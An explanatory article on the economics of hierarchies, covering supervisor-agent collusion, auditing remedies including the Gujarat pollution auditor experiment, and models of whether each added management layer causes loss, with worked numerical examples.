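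How much the principal loses depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. If the supervisor is risk-neutral and can afford a fixed fee, the principal can sell it the whole operation. Because the supervisor then keeps the output and pays the agent, it has no reason to accept a bribe for hiding information. In the example, the principal could charge 37 in advance and earn as much as it would with an honest supervisor. Tirole relates this case to a 1972 proposal by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz that the person who monitors a team should be its residual claimant.

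But the sale exposes the supervisor to a lot of risk. After paying the fee, it gains 11 if it can prove that conditions are good but loses 7 if conditions are poor and it has no proof. Its average gain is zero, so a risk-averse supervisor would insist on a lower fee.

At the other extreme, an infinitely risk-averse supervisor judges a contract by its worst possible outcome. It places no value in advance on a reward that it receives only if it finds proof, so the principal cannot lower its salary by promising rewards. The best contract pays the supervisor a constant wage, and the supervisor never reports anything that harms the agent. Mookherjee notes that the principal still gains from hiring this supervisor for its work as an advocate, if it has no better job available.

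### The price of a report

A simplified example illustrates how the price of a bribe determines the value of supervision. Suppose conditions are good, and the supervisor finds proof of this half the time. The supervisor's silence is worth 10 to the agent. Side payments lose 20% of their value, perhaps because the agent pays in favours that the supervisor values less than money. Limited liability protects the supervisor, so the principal cannot recover the supervisor's rewards by lowering the supervisor's salary.

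An honest supervisor would save the principal 10 half the time, or 5 on average. A supervisor who can be bribed would receive up to 8 for staying silent, so the principal must pay 8 for a report. The principal then saves only 2 per report, or 1 on average.

| Share of side payment lost | Reward needed for a report | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 |

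If the supervisor always found proof, the saving would rise from 1 to 2. Increasing the loss on side payments from 20% to 50% instead would raise it from 1 to 2.5. So the principal may gain more by making bribes harder to pay than by helping the supervisor find proof more often.

The floor on pay matters as much as the bribe. Without the floor, a risk-neutral supervisor who expects a reward of 8 half the time would accept a salary 4 lower, and the principal would save 5 again. A risk-averse supervisor would also want a risk premium. With a risk aversion of r = 0.1, the premium is about 0.8 by the formula from the one-task model, so the principal would save 4.2.

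### Rules, rotation and short relationships

Side contracts are illegal or at least embarrassing, so the parties usually cannot enforce them in court. They are easier to keep when people expect to work together for a long time and can return favours. Tirole therefore argues that long relationships have a drawback as well as the usual benefits. To limit collusion, firms can rotate supervisors between jobs, hire consultants for short periods or bring in outside auditors. Tirole gives the same reason for having independent corps of civil servants who move between posts.

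A principal can also give supervisors less discretion. Agents have a reason to bribe supervisors whose reports influence pay and promotion, but much less reason under impersonal rules, such as promotion by seniority. In the numerical example, an honest supervisor is worth hiring for any salary below 3, but one who can be bribed only for a salary below 1. If the bribable supervisor's salary is above 1, the principal does better by ignoring the supervisor and paying by a fixed rule. Tirole concludes that organisations tend to become bureaucracies and that middle managers use less of their discretion than their knowledge would allow.

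As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Parisian accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they usually sided with the workers. At the tobacco monopoly, the technical engineer protected the privileges of his maintenance workers.

This evidence shows that supervisors withhold information, but not that anyone pays them to. A foreman may side with the workers because he likes them or has to keep working with them. Tirole counts such favours as side payments, which makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove. The spread of rules can also be explained without collusion, since Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed rigid bureaucratic rules to poor measurement. Tirole calls the implications indirect evidence that fits "casual observation".

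### More than a compounded inefficiency

A three-tier hierarchy is open to collusion, a problem that neither of its two-party relationships has on its own. An agent who deals directly with the principal has nobody to collude with, but adding a third party makes collusion possible. Tirole's central claim is therefore that the analysis of hierarchies "does not simply boil down to" the inefficiency in each principal-agent relationship, even if that inefficiency compounds with the number of relationships.

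Tirole illustrates this with a factory where an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. The principal cannot check quality itself and can base pay only on delivery and the engineer's report. If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can give the engineer a fixed salary and learn everything the engineer knows. It doesn't matter whether the principal pays the worker directly or through the engineer. But if the engineer and the worker can pay each other secretly, the engineer always reports fewer faults and they share the proceeds. The principal then learns nothing, however much it offers, and should not hire an engineer.

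Tirole calls this example extreme. If the principal later observes something related to quality, such as returned goods, it can tie the engineer's reward to that, which gives him a reason to be strict. The engineer can also forge his report in the worker's favour, whereas the supervisor in the 1986 model can only hide evidence and so remains of some value to the principal.

A principal that knows collusion is possible is no worse off than it would be without a supervisor, because it can always ignore the supervisor's reports and save the salary. Collusion reduces only the benefit of adding the supervisor as a third tier. Whether a fourth or fifth tier brings further losses is a separate question.

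### Outside auditors and heavier punishments

A principal can prevent collusion by having a second person check the supervisor. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who rely on auditors' reports about a manager with private information. Internal auditors cost nothing to use but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random to check the internal auditors' reports.

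In the bribe illustration, suppose an external auditor checks one silent report in four and always finds any proof the supervisor has hidden. The supervisor's silence is then worth only 7.5 to the agent, and the supervisor would receive at most 6 for it, so the principal can lower the reward for reporting proof from 8 to 6. Each check costs money, so the principal will not want to check every silent report.

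Heavier punishment for the agent can make collusion more expensive to prevent. Suppose the agent would also lose its job, worth another 15, if exposed. The supervisor's silence is then worth 25 to the agent, and the principal must offer the supervisor 20 instead of 8 to outbid the agent. Kofman and Lawarree find that the principal should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit, auditing is free and everyone is risk-neutral. Punishment still matters in their model, because auditors are worth using only if the manager's liability is high and the auditors have good information.

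The external auditor in this model is honest by assumption. In practice, a principal may not know which of its auditors would accept a bribe, a case Kofman and Lawarree (1996) study in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*. To deter collusion, the principal must pay the reward to honest and dishonest auditors alike, although the honest ones would have reported anyway. If it allows collusion, it saves the reward but gets no useful reports from the dishonest ones.

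In the illustration, paying every supervisor 8 for a report saves 1 on average. Paying nothing saves 5 with an honest supervisor and 0 with a dishonest one. If more than one supervisor in five is honest, the principal does better by paying no reward and tolerating some bribery. So the result that the principal can confine itself to collusion-proof contracts depends on its knowing whether the supervisor is honest.

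### When the parties know less about each other

In Tirole's model, the agent knows exactly what the supervisor has found, so the two can easily agree on a bribe. In work published from 1997 onward, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied side contracts between parties who have private information about themselves. These parties have to get each other to tell the truth before they can cheat the principal together, which can make collusion less effective.

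For example, suppose silence is worth 10 to half of all agents and 4 to the rest, the principal pays 2 for a report, and side payments lose 20% of their value. A supervisor who could tell the agents apart would sell silence to all of them, since even the smaller bribe would bring in 3.2. A supervisor who cannot tell them apart does best to ask every agent for 10. Half of them pay, which gives the supervisor 8 from each, and the supervisor reports the others for the reward of 2. The principal therefore gets half of the reports for a reward that would otherwise have produced none. A principal may gain from keeping supervisor and agent uncertain about each other, which is another argument for rotation.

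The supervisor and agent can also collude before monitoring, with the agent paying the supervisor not to look. Mehmet Bac and Serkan Kucuksenel (2006) distinguished this from the collusion in Tirole's model, where supervising takes no effort, so supervisors can sell only their silence about proof they already have.

A reward just large enough to stop the supervisor from hiding proof is too small to make it search if searching is costly and the agent can bribe it not to. Suppose searching costs the supervisor 0.5. It finds proof half the time, so an agent in good conditions would pay up to 5 to prevent the search, of which 4 reaches the supervisor. With a reward of 8 for a report, the supervisor expects 3.5 from searching, so it accepts the bribe. The principal has to raise the reward to 9, which cuts its average saving from 1 to 0.5. If searching costs 1, the reward must be 10 and the saving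 disappears.

All these versions depend on what the supervisor can fake. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* examines how restrictive Tirole's assumption of hard evidence is. The result of an experiment is hard information, while a subjective assessment is soft. If a supervisor can invent bad news, rewarding such reports encourages false accusations, and the supervisor could also extort money from an innocent agent by threatening a bad report. When information is soft, the principal needs some way to reward accuracy instead of bad news.

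### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these remedies together. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor and the regulator is the principal. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, so a plant could hire one known to be lenient instead of making a hidden side payment.

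The price of an audit suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. The rules included some of the safeguards that Tirole recommends. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, but this was a weak safeguard because the plant also chose the next auditor. The regulator could also withdraw the licence of any auditor it caught filing false reports.

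Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
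- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The last part deals with soft information. The fee rewarded auditors for agreeing with an independent reading, so an auditor who exaggerated pollution would lose money just like one who understated it.

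Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system without telling their auditors beforehand, so the researchers could compare audit reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported within the limit over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
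| Particulate readings that backchecks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particulates, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the cluster of particulate readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) shows that some false reports continued.

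Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants under the reform than at other plants, so better auditors joining the programme cannot explain the result. Higher pay alone cannot explain it either. The average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs, so an auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by taking the fee and inventing the readings.

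The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the parts were introduced as a package. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after allowing for trends. But all the reformed plants got the bonus at the same time, so this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Backchecks would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and higher fees without backchecks would still allow side payments.

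The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters.

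This is because the regulator seldom took harsh action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up. A principal gains little from paying for honest supervision in cases where it does not act on the reports.

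Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, although they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the effects might weaken over a longer period if the colleges that did the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

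## Whether each extra layer adds a loss

Tirole's hierarchy always has three tiers, so it doesn't show how much loss a fourth or a tenth would add. Other economists have modeled hierarchies in which the number of layers can vary. Some find that every layer adds a loss, and others find that none does. Their results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what the people in the middle know, when those people sign their contracts and how much they can afford to lose.

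### A fixed fraction at each handover

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) assumed that each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what the superior intended. The losses compound, so a fraction aᵏ of the intentions at the top survives k handovers. If a is 90%, 73% survives three handovers and 53% survives six.

To see how this limits a firm, suppose each manager has five subordinates. A production worker earns 1 and produces output worth 3 if nothing is lost. People at each level earn twice as much as those one level below, and the wage bill includes the top person's pay.

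| Layers | Production workers | Wage bill | Profit if 80% survives each handover | Profit if 90% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 39 | 9 | 22 |
| 4 | 125 | 203 | −11 | 70 |
| 5 | 625 | 1,031 | −263 | 199 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 5,187 | −2,115 | 349 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 25,999 | −13,711 | −1,088 |

The best size for the firm is 25 production workers when a is 80% and 3,125 when a is 90%. If nothing were lost, the firm could grow without limit, because each worker would bring in 3 and cost less than 1.67, including managers' wages. The limit on size therefore comes entirely from a, a fraction that Williamson assumed rather than derived. Mookherjee describes much of the later work as an attempt to explain this fraction through incentives.

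Williamson's evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one case, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it, each from the previous copy. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that later experiments also found more errors in longer chains. Williamson thought firms would lose control in this way even if everyone shared the same goals, and would lose more control if their goals differed.

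These experiments are good evidence that messages degrade, but not that the same fraction survives each time. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors in check, so that a firm could grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true if each person has only the previous copy, but a manager who can read the original instruction or inspect the shop floor can correct errors introduced by the people in between.

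An extra layer can even reduce the loss if the number of workers stays the same. In a second version of his model, Williamson let the fraction of a manager's intentions that survives each handover, a, fall as the number of subordinates per manager, s, rises, with a = e^(−ks²). If k = 0.004, a manager with ten subordinates gets 67% of his intentions carried out, and one with five gets 90%. A firm with 100 workers needs only two handovers if each manager has ten subordinates, and 45% of the top manager's intentions survive. With at most five subordinates per manager, it needs three handovers, but 74% survive.

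### Supervisors who need supervising

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive the loss from a model of shirking. In the model, each employee chooses what fraction of the week to work. Supervisors check some employees at random and report honestly. The firm pays checked employees for the time they worked and everyone else for a full week.

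An owner can control only so many workers herself. With each one she adds, she is less likely to check any one of them, so they all work less. To grow further, she has to hire supervisors, who may also shirk and need supervision themselves.

Suppose she does best with ten workers, who then work 80% of the week. A full week's work is worth 10 and the wage is 5, so each worker produces 8 and brings in a profit of 3. If she makes these ten people supervisors, pays them as before and checks them as often as before, they will still work 80% of the week, which is enough time for each of them to watch eight workers as closely as she watched ten.

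| Layers below the owner | Production workers | Supervisors | Revenue | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 640 | 450 | 190 |
| 3 | 640 | 90 | 5,120 | 3,650 | 1,470 |

When a worker becomes a supervisor, the firm gives up output worth 8 and gains eight workers who together bring in 24. Profit therefore grows without limit as the firm adds layers. Calvo and Wellisz proved this for any firm whose owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing production work herself. The losses don't compound, because workers respond only to their own pay and to how closely their own supervisor watches them. When supervisors shirk, the firm needs more of them, but the workers at the bottom put in the same effort however many layers there are.

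Calvo and Wellisz found that whether each extra layer adds a loss depends on whether employees know when someone is checking on them. If they do, they work only during the checks. Keeping ten people at work for 80% of the week then takes eight weeks of supervisors' time. Keeping those supervisors at work takes another eight weeks from the people above them, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week. Extra layers are therefore useless. But Mookherjee notes that the firm can again grow indefinitely if supervisors can make some checks without warning.

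Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that Camacho and White refuted the theory mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee's later survey nevertheless sets out the proof and reports that the result still holds under several changes, such as judging supervisors by their workers' output or having supervisors with overlapping areas check one another. The assumptions are easier to question than the replication argument. They require that the firm can keep hiring identical people at the same wage and selling at the same price, and that its supervisors report honestly. Datta (1996) gives an example in which supervisors and workers can collude and a firm's size does have a limit. The firm deters collusion by looking for inconsistencies between audits at successive layers, and a larger firm is less likely to find them.

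Yingyi Qian (1994) obtained a limit by assuming that revenue is proportional to the product of the effort at every level. A supervisor who works 80% of the week therefore cuts the output of everyone below by a fifth, in addition to any effect on how hard they work. In the example above, profit would then be 30 with one layer below the owner, 62 with two and −373 with three, so the best firm has two. The limit disappears if people can only work fully or not at all, because everyone then works fully and no shortfalls multiply.

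Qian derives effort and pay at each level from incentives, but he still assumes that the losses multiply. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on subordinates. Managers may do other work, such as planning, but the model would have to include this work before we could tell whether its effects multiply down the hierarchy.

### A margin at every layer

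McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, trace the loss to private information. Someone in the firm knows more than others about what the firm can do, and the cost of using that knowledge rises with the number of layers between that person and the decision maker.

A chain of prices shows how this can happen. A principal values a good at 1. Only the agent knows its cost of making the good, and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the principal offers a price p, the agent accepts whenever its cost is below p, which happens with probability p. The principal's average profit is p(1 − p), so its best price is 1/2, and the agent produces the good half the time.

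Now suppose an intermediary, such as a supervisor, buys from the agent and sells to the principal but knows no more about the agent's cost than the principal does. If the principal offers the intermediary a price q and the intermediary offers the agent p, the intermediary earns p(q − p) on average, which is highest at p = q/2. The principal therefore gets the good with probability q/2 and earns (q/2)(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1/2. The intermediary then offers the agent only 1/4. With a second intermediary, each offers half of what it will receive, and the agent's price falls to 1/8.

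| Intermediaries | Probability of production | Principal's profit | Intermediaries' profit | Agent's rent | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 44% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 23% |

Each intermediary in this chain keeps a margin because a lower offer leaves it more profit whenever the agent accepts, and it ignores what the principal loses when the agent refuses. Economists call this double marginalisation. It arises here even though nobody shirks or garbles a message, and it also occurs when a manufacturer and a retailer each add a mark-up to the same product.

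Unlike Williamson's fraction, the loss here follows from the incentives, but its size depends on the distribution of costs. If low costs are more likely, so that the agent's cost is below p with probability √p, each intermediary reduces the probability of production to 58% of its previous level instead of 50%. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in the working-paper version of *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, found that the inefficiency depends on both the elasticity of demand and the length of the hierarchy. They also concluded in 1995 that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry, because the hierarchy cannot work without rents.

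### Charging the intermediary in advance

Suppose the principal instead promises the intermediary the full value of the good, 1, and charges it a fee before anyone talks to the agent. If the intermediary offers the agent a price of p, it now expects to earn p(1 − p) before subtracting the fee, so it offers 1/2, just as the principal would. Production again occurs half the time. The intermediary expects to earn 1/4, so if it is risk-neutral it will pay a fee of 1/4, and the principal earns what it would without an intermediary.

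Adding a second intermediary changes nothing, because the first one pays the principal 1/4, passes on the promise of 1 and collects 1/4 from the second. For the same reason, Tirole's risk-neutral supervisor could buy the whole operation.

The fee removes the intermediaries' margins but not the agent's rent. The good is always worth more than it costs to make, but it is still produced only half the time because the agent knew its cost before it received an offer.

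Limited liability prevents this solution if the intermediary can pay nothing in advance. Often the intermediary can pay something, and the table shows the principal's best combination of price and fee in that case.

| Most the intermediary can pay in advance | Price promised to it | Probability of production | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
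| 0.111 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 0.250 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The first 0.063 of the fee gives the principal the profit that the intermediary would have made anyway, so it doesn't change production. The intermediary will pay a larger fee only if the principal also promises a higher price, and that higher price leads the intermediary to offer the agent more.

Risk aversion, by contrast, makes delegation more expensive in this example without making each further layer expensive. An intermediary that has paid 0.25 for the full value of the good gains 0.25 if the agent accepts and loses 0.25 if the agent refuses. With a risk aversion of r = 1, it would pay only about 0.22 to take this gamble. But a second intermediary need not add another risk premium, because the first can resell the whole gamble for the same fee and bear no risk itself.

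### When delegation costs nothing

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, proved a similar result for a harder case, in which the middle party also does some of the work. The principal contracts with one agent, who can produce or subcontract to another agent. Each agent privately knows its own cost. The benchmark is what the principal could earn by contracting with both directly. By the revelation principle, delegation can at best match this benchmark if communication is free, the principal can commit to its contracts and the agents do not collude.

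Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, lists three conditions under which it does:

- The principal contracts with the first agent before that agent communicates or contracts with the subcontractor.
- The first agent is risk-neutral and has no limited liability, so it can accept a loss in some cases.
- The principal can observe either what the first agent pays the subcontractor or how much the first agent produces itself, as well as the final output.

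For example, suppose the principal needs one unit of a good worth 1, either of two agents can make it, and each agent's cost is uniform on [0, 1]. If the principal contracts with both agents, it can hold an auction with a maximum price of 1/2. It buys from the cheaper agent if that agent's cost is below 1/2, and its average profit is 0.417.

If the principal delegates and pays only for the finished good, the first agent keeps too much of the work. Suppose its own cost is 0.4. If it offers the subcontractor a price p, it saves 0.4 − p with probability p, so it maximizes its expected saving by offering 0.2. A subcontractor with a cost of 0.3 refuses, and the first agent does the job itself at the higher cost of 0.4.

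The principal can correct this by paying the first agent half of the good's value minus half of what that agent pays the subcontractor. A payment of 0.3 to the subcontractor then costs the first agent only 0.15, while doing the work itself still costs it the full 0.4. The first agent's best offer rises to 0.4, so the subcontractor gets the job whenever it is cheaper. A share of one half is right when costs are uniformly distributed. Other distributions require other shares, and the share may have to depend on the cost the first agent reports.

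| Arrangement | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|
| Contracts with both agents directly | 0.417 |
| Delegates, with one price for the finished good and a fee | 0.379 |
| Delegates, with the half share and a fee of 0.125 | 0.417 |
| Delegates, with the half share but no fee | 0.292 |

The first agent in this contract keeps only half of the profit, and Mookherjee stresses that this sharing aligns its interests with the principal's. Selling the agent the firm would make it the full residual claimant, but it would have the same reason as before to offer the subcontractor too little.

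Mookherjee and Reichelstein later extended the result to hierarchies with any number of layers and branches. Contracts first pass down the hierarchy, then cost reports pass up it, and finally production targets pass down. Each manager adds up the costs of the departments below and reports a single figure. This requires the hierarchy to match the technology, so that each department makes an intermediate product at a constant cost per unit and one number is enough to describe its cost. If the three conditions also hold at every level, the principal loses nothing, however many layers there are.

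### What breaks when a condition fails

| Condition | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| The intermediary signs before it deals with the agent below | It knows what the agent will cost before it signs, and earns a rent on that knowledge |
| The intermediary can bear losses | The principal cannot collect the fee, so the intermediary keeps a margin |
| The intermediary is risk-neutral | The principal has to pay a risk premium or give it a smaller stake |
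| The principal observes payments or the division of work | The intermediary keeps work that the agent below could do more cheaply |
| The intermediary and the agent below cannot collude | They inflate the recorded payment and share the proceeds |

The order of contracting matters even if the intermediary has plenty of money. Suppose the intermediary in the price chain settles terms with the agent before it signs with the principal. To reach an agent with a slightly higher cost c, it must also pay more to every lower-cost agent, so its marginal cost of production is 2c instead of c. Once it knows c, it will sign only if the principal's price, after any fee, is at least 2c. The principal's best price is 1/2, and production occurs only if c is below 1/4. The fee no longer helps, because an intermediary that already knows it will lose money refuses to sign.

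If the final product needs inputs from both agents in fixed proportions, the first agent cannot take over the subcontractor's work, so the principal does not have to observe who did what. David Baron and David Besanko studied this case in 1992. The first agent may still produce too much. Suppose costs are uniformly distributed and each agent's cost is 0.3. The principal counts each cost double to allow for information rents, so the good costs it 1.2 and is not worth making. The first agent doubles only the subcontractor's cost, so its total is 0.9 and it wants to go ahead. In Baron and Besanko's solution, the principal decides how much to produce and delegates only the subcontracting.

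Collusion is harder to deal with, because the payment rule that corrects the division of work also rewards false invoices. If the first agent reports paying the subcontractor 0.2 more than the true price, its pay falls by 0.1. The subcontractor can secretly hand back the 0.2, so the two gain 0.1 at the principal's expense. A principal that sees recorded payments but not kickbacks therefore doesn't really meet the third condition.

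Antoine Faure-Grimaud, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (2003) allowed the supervisor and the agent to collude. In their model, the agent's cost is either high or low, and the supervisor receives an imperfect signal of which it is. They found that the principal does as well by contracting only with the supervisor, who then contracts with the agent, as by contracting with both. This result is weaker than the one without collusion, because delegation only matches an arrangement that is itself open to collusion.

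The result also depends on what the supervisor knows and what the supervisor and agent can collude over. Gorkem Celik found that delegation does strictly worse when there are three possible costs and the supervisor can only narrow them down. Alberto Motta showed in 2009 that, in both settings, a principal who contracts directly can overcome collusion by letting the agent choose a contract with no supervisor. His result requires that the supervisor and agent cannot collude over whether to sign. Mookherjee concludes that economists have not yet settled how to model collusion or what it implies for delegation.

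### Layers that add something

The models so far give the principal little reason to have intermediaries, so at best an extra layer does no harm. A manager who knows more than the principal can make a layer worth having, even if the manager earns a rent from this knowledge. Mookherjee reports that the layer's value depends on whether the agents' inputs are substitutes or complements.

Suppose a manager knows both agents' costs exactly and buys from them at cost. The principal sees neither cost and offers the manager a price for the finished good, which is worth 1. Costs are again uniform on [0, 1].

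| What the good needs | Principal contracts with both agents | Principal contracts with an informed manager |
|---|---|---|
| An input from either agent | 0.417 | 0.385 |
| An input from both agents | 0.042 | 0.074 |

If either agent can supply the good, adding a manager removes the competition between them and lowers the principal's profit. If both inputs are necessary, an agent that holds out for more money has no reason to consider that it also puts the other agent's sale at risk. A manager who buys both inputs takes that risk into account, because the manager would lose the whole deal, so the extra layer raises the principal's profit.

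Delegation can also help if agents cannot tell the principal everything they know. In the subcontracting example, suppose each agent can give the principal only one yes-or-no answer. The principal then earns at most about 0.408 by contracting with both, even if it adapts its second question to the first answer. With the half-share contract it still earns 0.417, because the first agent uses its exact knowledge of its own cost to set the subcontract price, and the subcontractor only has to accept or refuse. Melumad and his colleagues proved in 1992 that, under the same three conditions, the principal earns more by delegating when agents are limited to any finite number of messages.

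This proof compares delegation with direct contracts that allow each agent only one round of communication. In 2008, Mookherjee and Masatoshi Tsumagari allowed several rounds. They found that a principal who can verify the agents' messages to one another does just as well by contracting directly with each agent and leaving production decisions to them. On this account, the gain comes from letting informed people decide, which doesn't require a chain of contracts.

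Buffa, Liu and White find another benefit of an extra layer in teams whose members cannot see one another's contracts. Each member may worry that the principal has given the others too little reason to work. If the principal lets one member set everybody's bonuses, this "team leader" can see that the incentives are strong enough, and effort rises. But the leader takes too much of the pay budget, which distorts how effort is divided within the team. If the contracts are public, delegating pay decisions this way is never optimal.

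### How much a layer costs

The no-loss theorems are mathematically stronger than Williamson's account because they derive their result from incentives, but their conditions are demanding. Mookherjee thinks they are a better fit for a government buying from a large, wealthy contractor than for a firm employing salaried managers, because most managers dislike risk and cannot pay for their jobs in advance. He suspects that the costs of delegation grow with a firm's size for this reason, but in 2006 he was still waiting for explicit models of the effect. In 2009, he wrote that economists had not yet fully explained Williamson's control loss through incentives.

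Firms may also stop growing for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) models managers who need time to process information. Delegating decisions allows larger hierarchies, but delays accumulate and administrative costs rise, so the hierarchy still has a maximum size. A firm that slows down as it adds layers may therefore not be losing anything to self-interested managers.

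The loss per layer varies in these models, so the number of layers alone is a poor guide to the total loss. In the price chain with two intermediaries, for example, the probability of production is 1/8 if the intermediaries can pay nothing in advance and 1/2 if they are risk-neutral and can pay the full fee.

The models also mostly concern how much people produce and how much they are paid. Some allow the wrong person to do the work, as when the first agent keeps a job that the subcontractor could do more cheaply, but each person usually has only one kind of work. These results therefore don't show whether a longer chain also changes how people divide their effort among tasks.

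## How distorted measures combine down a chain

In many organisations, managers at several levels set performance measures for people whose work involves several tasks. Suppose a company pays its regional managers on profit, the regional managers pay shop managers on sales, and the shop managers pay staff for each extended warranty they sell. Each manager's chosen measure works fairly well for that manager's own bonus, but staff who push warranties on every customer may do little for the company. Whether a longer chain makes this worse depends on how the errors in successive measures combine.

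### What the published models cover

The closest work comes from accounting researchers who study managers with the power to set other people's pay. Hofmann and Indjejikian (2018), in *Authority and Accountability in Hierarchies*, note that their field has studied who should hold authority in a hierarchy far less than which measures firms should use. They distinguish between a middle manager's work supporting subordinates, monitoring them and setting their contracts. A manager should usually support or monitor only a few subordinates, because motivating the manager is costly, but can often set contracts for many. These results cover how many people report to a manager, but not the effect of adding more levels.

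*Transparency in Hierarchies* (Hofmann and Indjejikian, 2023) models a principal, a manager and several workers whose contracts the manager sets. Delegation motivates the manager to work harder, but the workers produce less. The manager dislikes risk and the principal does not, so the principal must pay an extra risk premium to motivate the manager and the team. More precise measures of the workers' performance reduce this loss, and the principal typically invests more in precision than it would if it contracted with the workers itself. But each worker has one task, measured by its output plus noise, so the model contains risk but no distortion in Baker's sense.

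*Performance Aggregation and Decentralized Contracting* (2016) weighs a similar loss of control over lower-level agents against the better risk sharing that delegation allows, and examines how this tradeoff changes when the accounts combine several people's results. None of these papers gives a general law relating distortion to the depth of the chain, and there doesn't appear to be one elsewhere in the literature.

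### Adding up the angles

Baker's model can be extended to a chain without much new machinery. The calculation that follows is an original extension, not a published result.

The principal values the tasks according to the vector f. It pays the first manager on one measure, the manager pays the next party on another, and so on. Only the last party works on the tasks. To isolate distortion, assume the measures contain no noise, so nobody has to be paid for bearing risk, and everyone can pay a fee in advance, so nobody keeps a rent. Let f and every measure's effect vector have length 1.

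The last party responds only to its own measure. If that measure is at an angle θ to f and its bonus rate is b, the surplus in Baker's model is b cos θ − ½b². The ideal surplus is ½, so

share of the ideal surplus = 2b cos θ − b²

The best rate is b = cos θ, which gives the familiar share cos²θ. The intermediate measures affect the work only through the last measure they lead to.

Suppose the first measure is at 20° to f, and each later measure is at 20° to the one before it. The principal loses 12% of the ideal surplus from a single handover. The loss from several handovers depends on the direction of each turn.

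| Handovers | Angle if all turn the same way | Share | Typical angle if directions are independent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 88% | 20° | 88% |
| 2 | 40° | 59% | 28° | 78% |
| 3 | 60° | 25% | 34° | 69% |
| 4 | 80° | 3% | 39° | 61% |
| 5 | 100° | 0% | 43° | 54% |

If every handover turns the measure in the same direction, the angles add up, and 3% of the ideal surplus remains after four handovers. After a fifth, paying on the last measure would reward work that on balance harms the principal, so the best bonus is zero.

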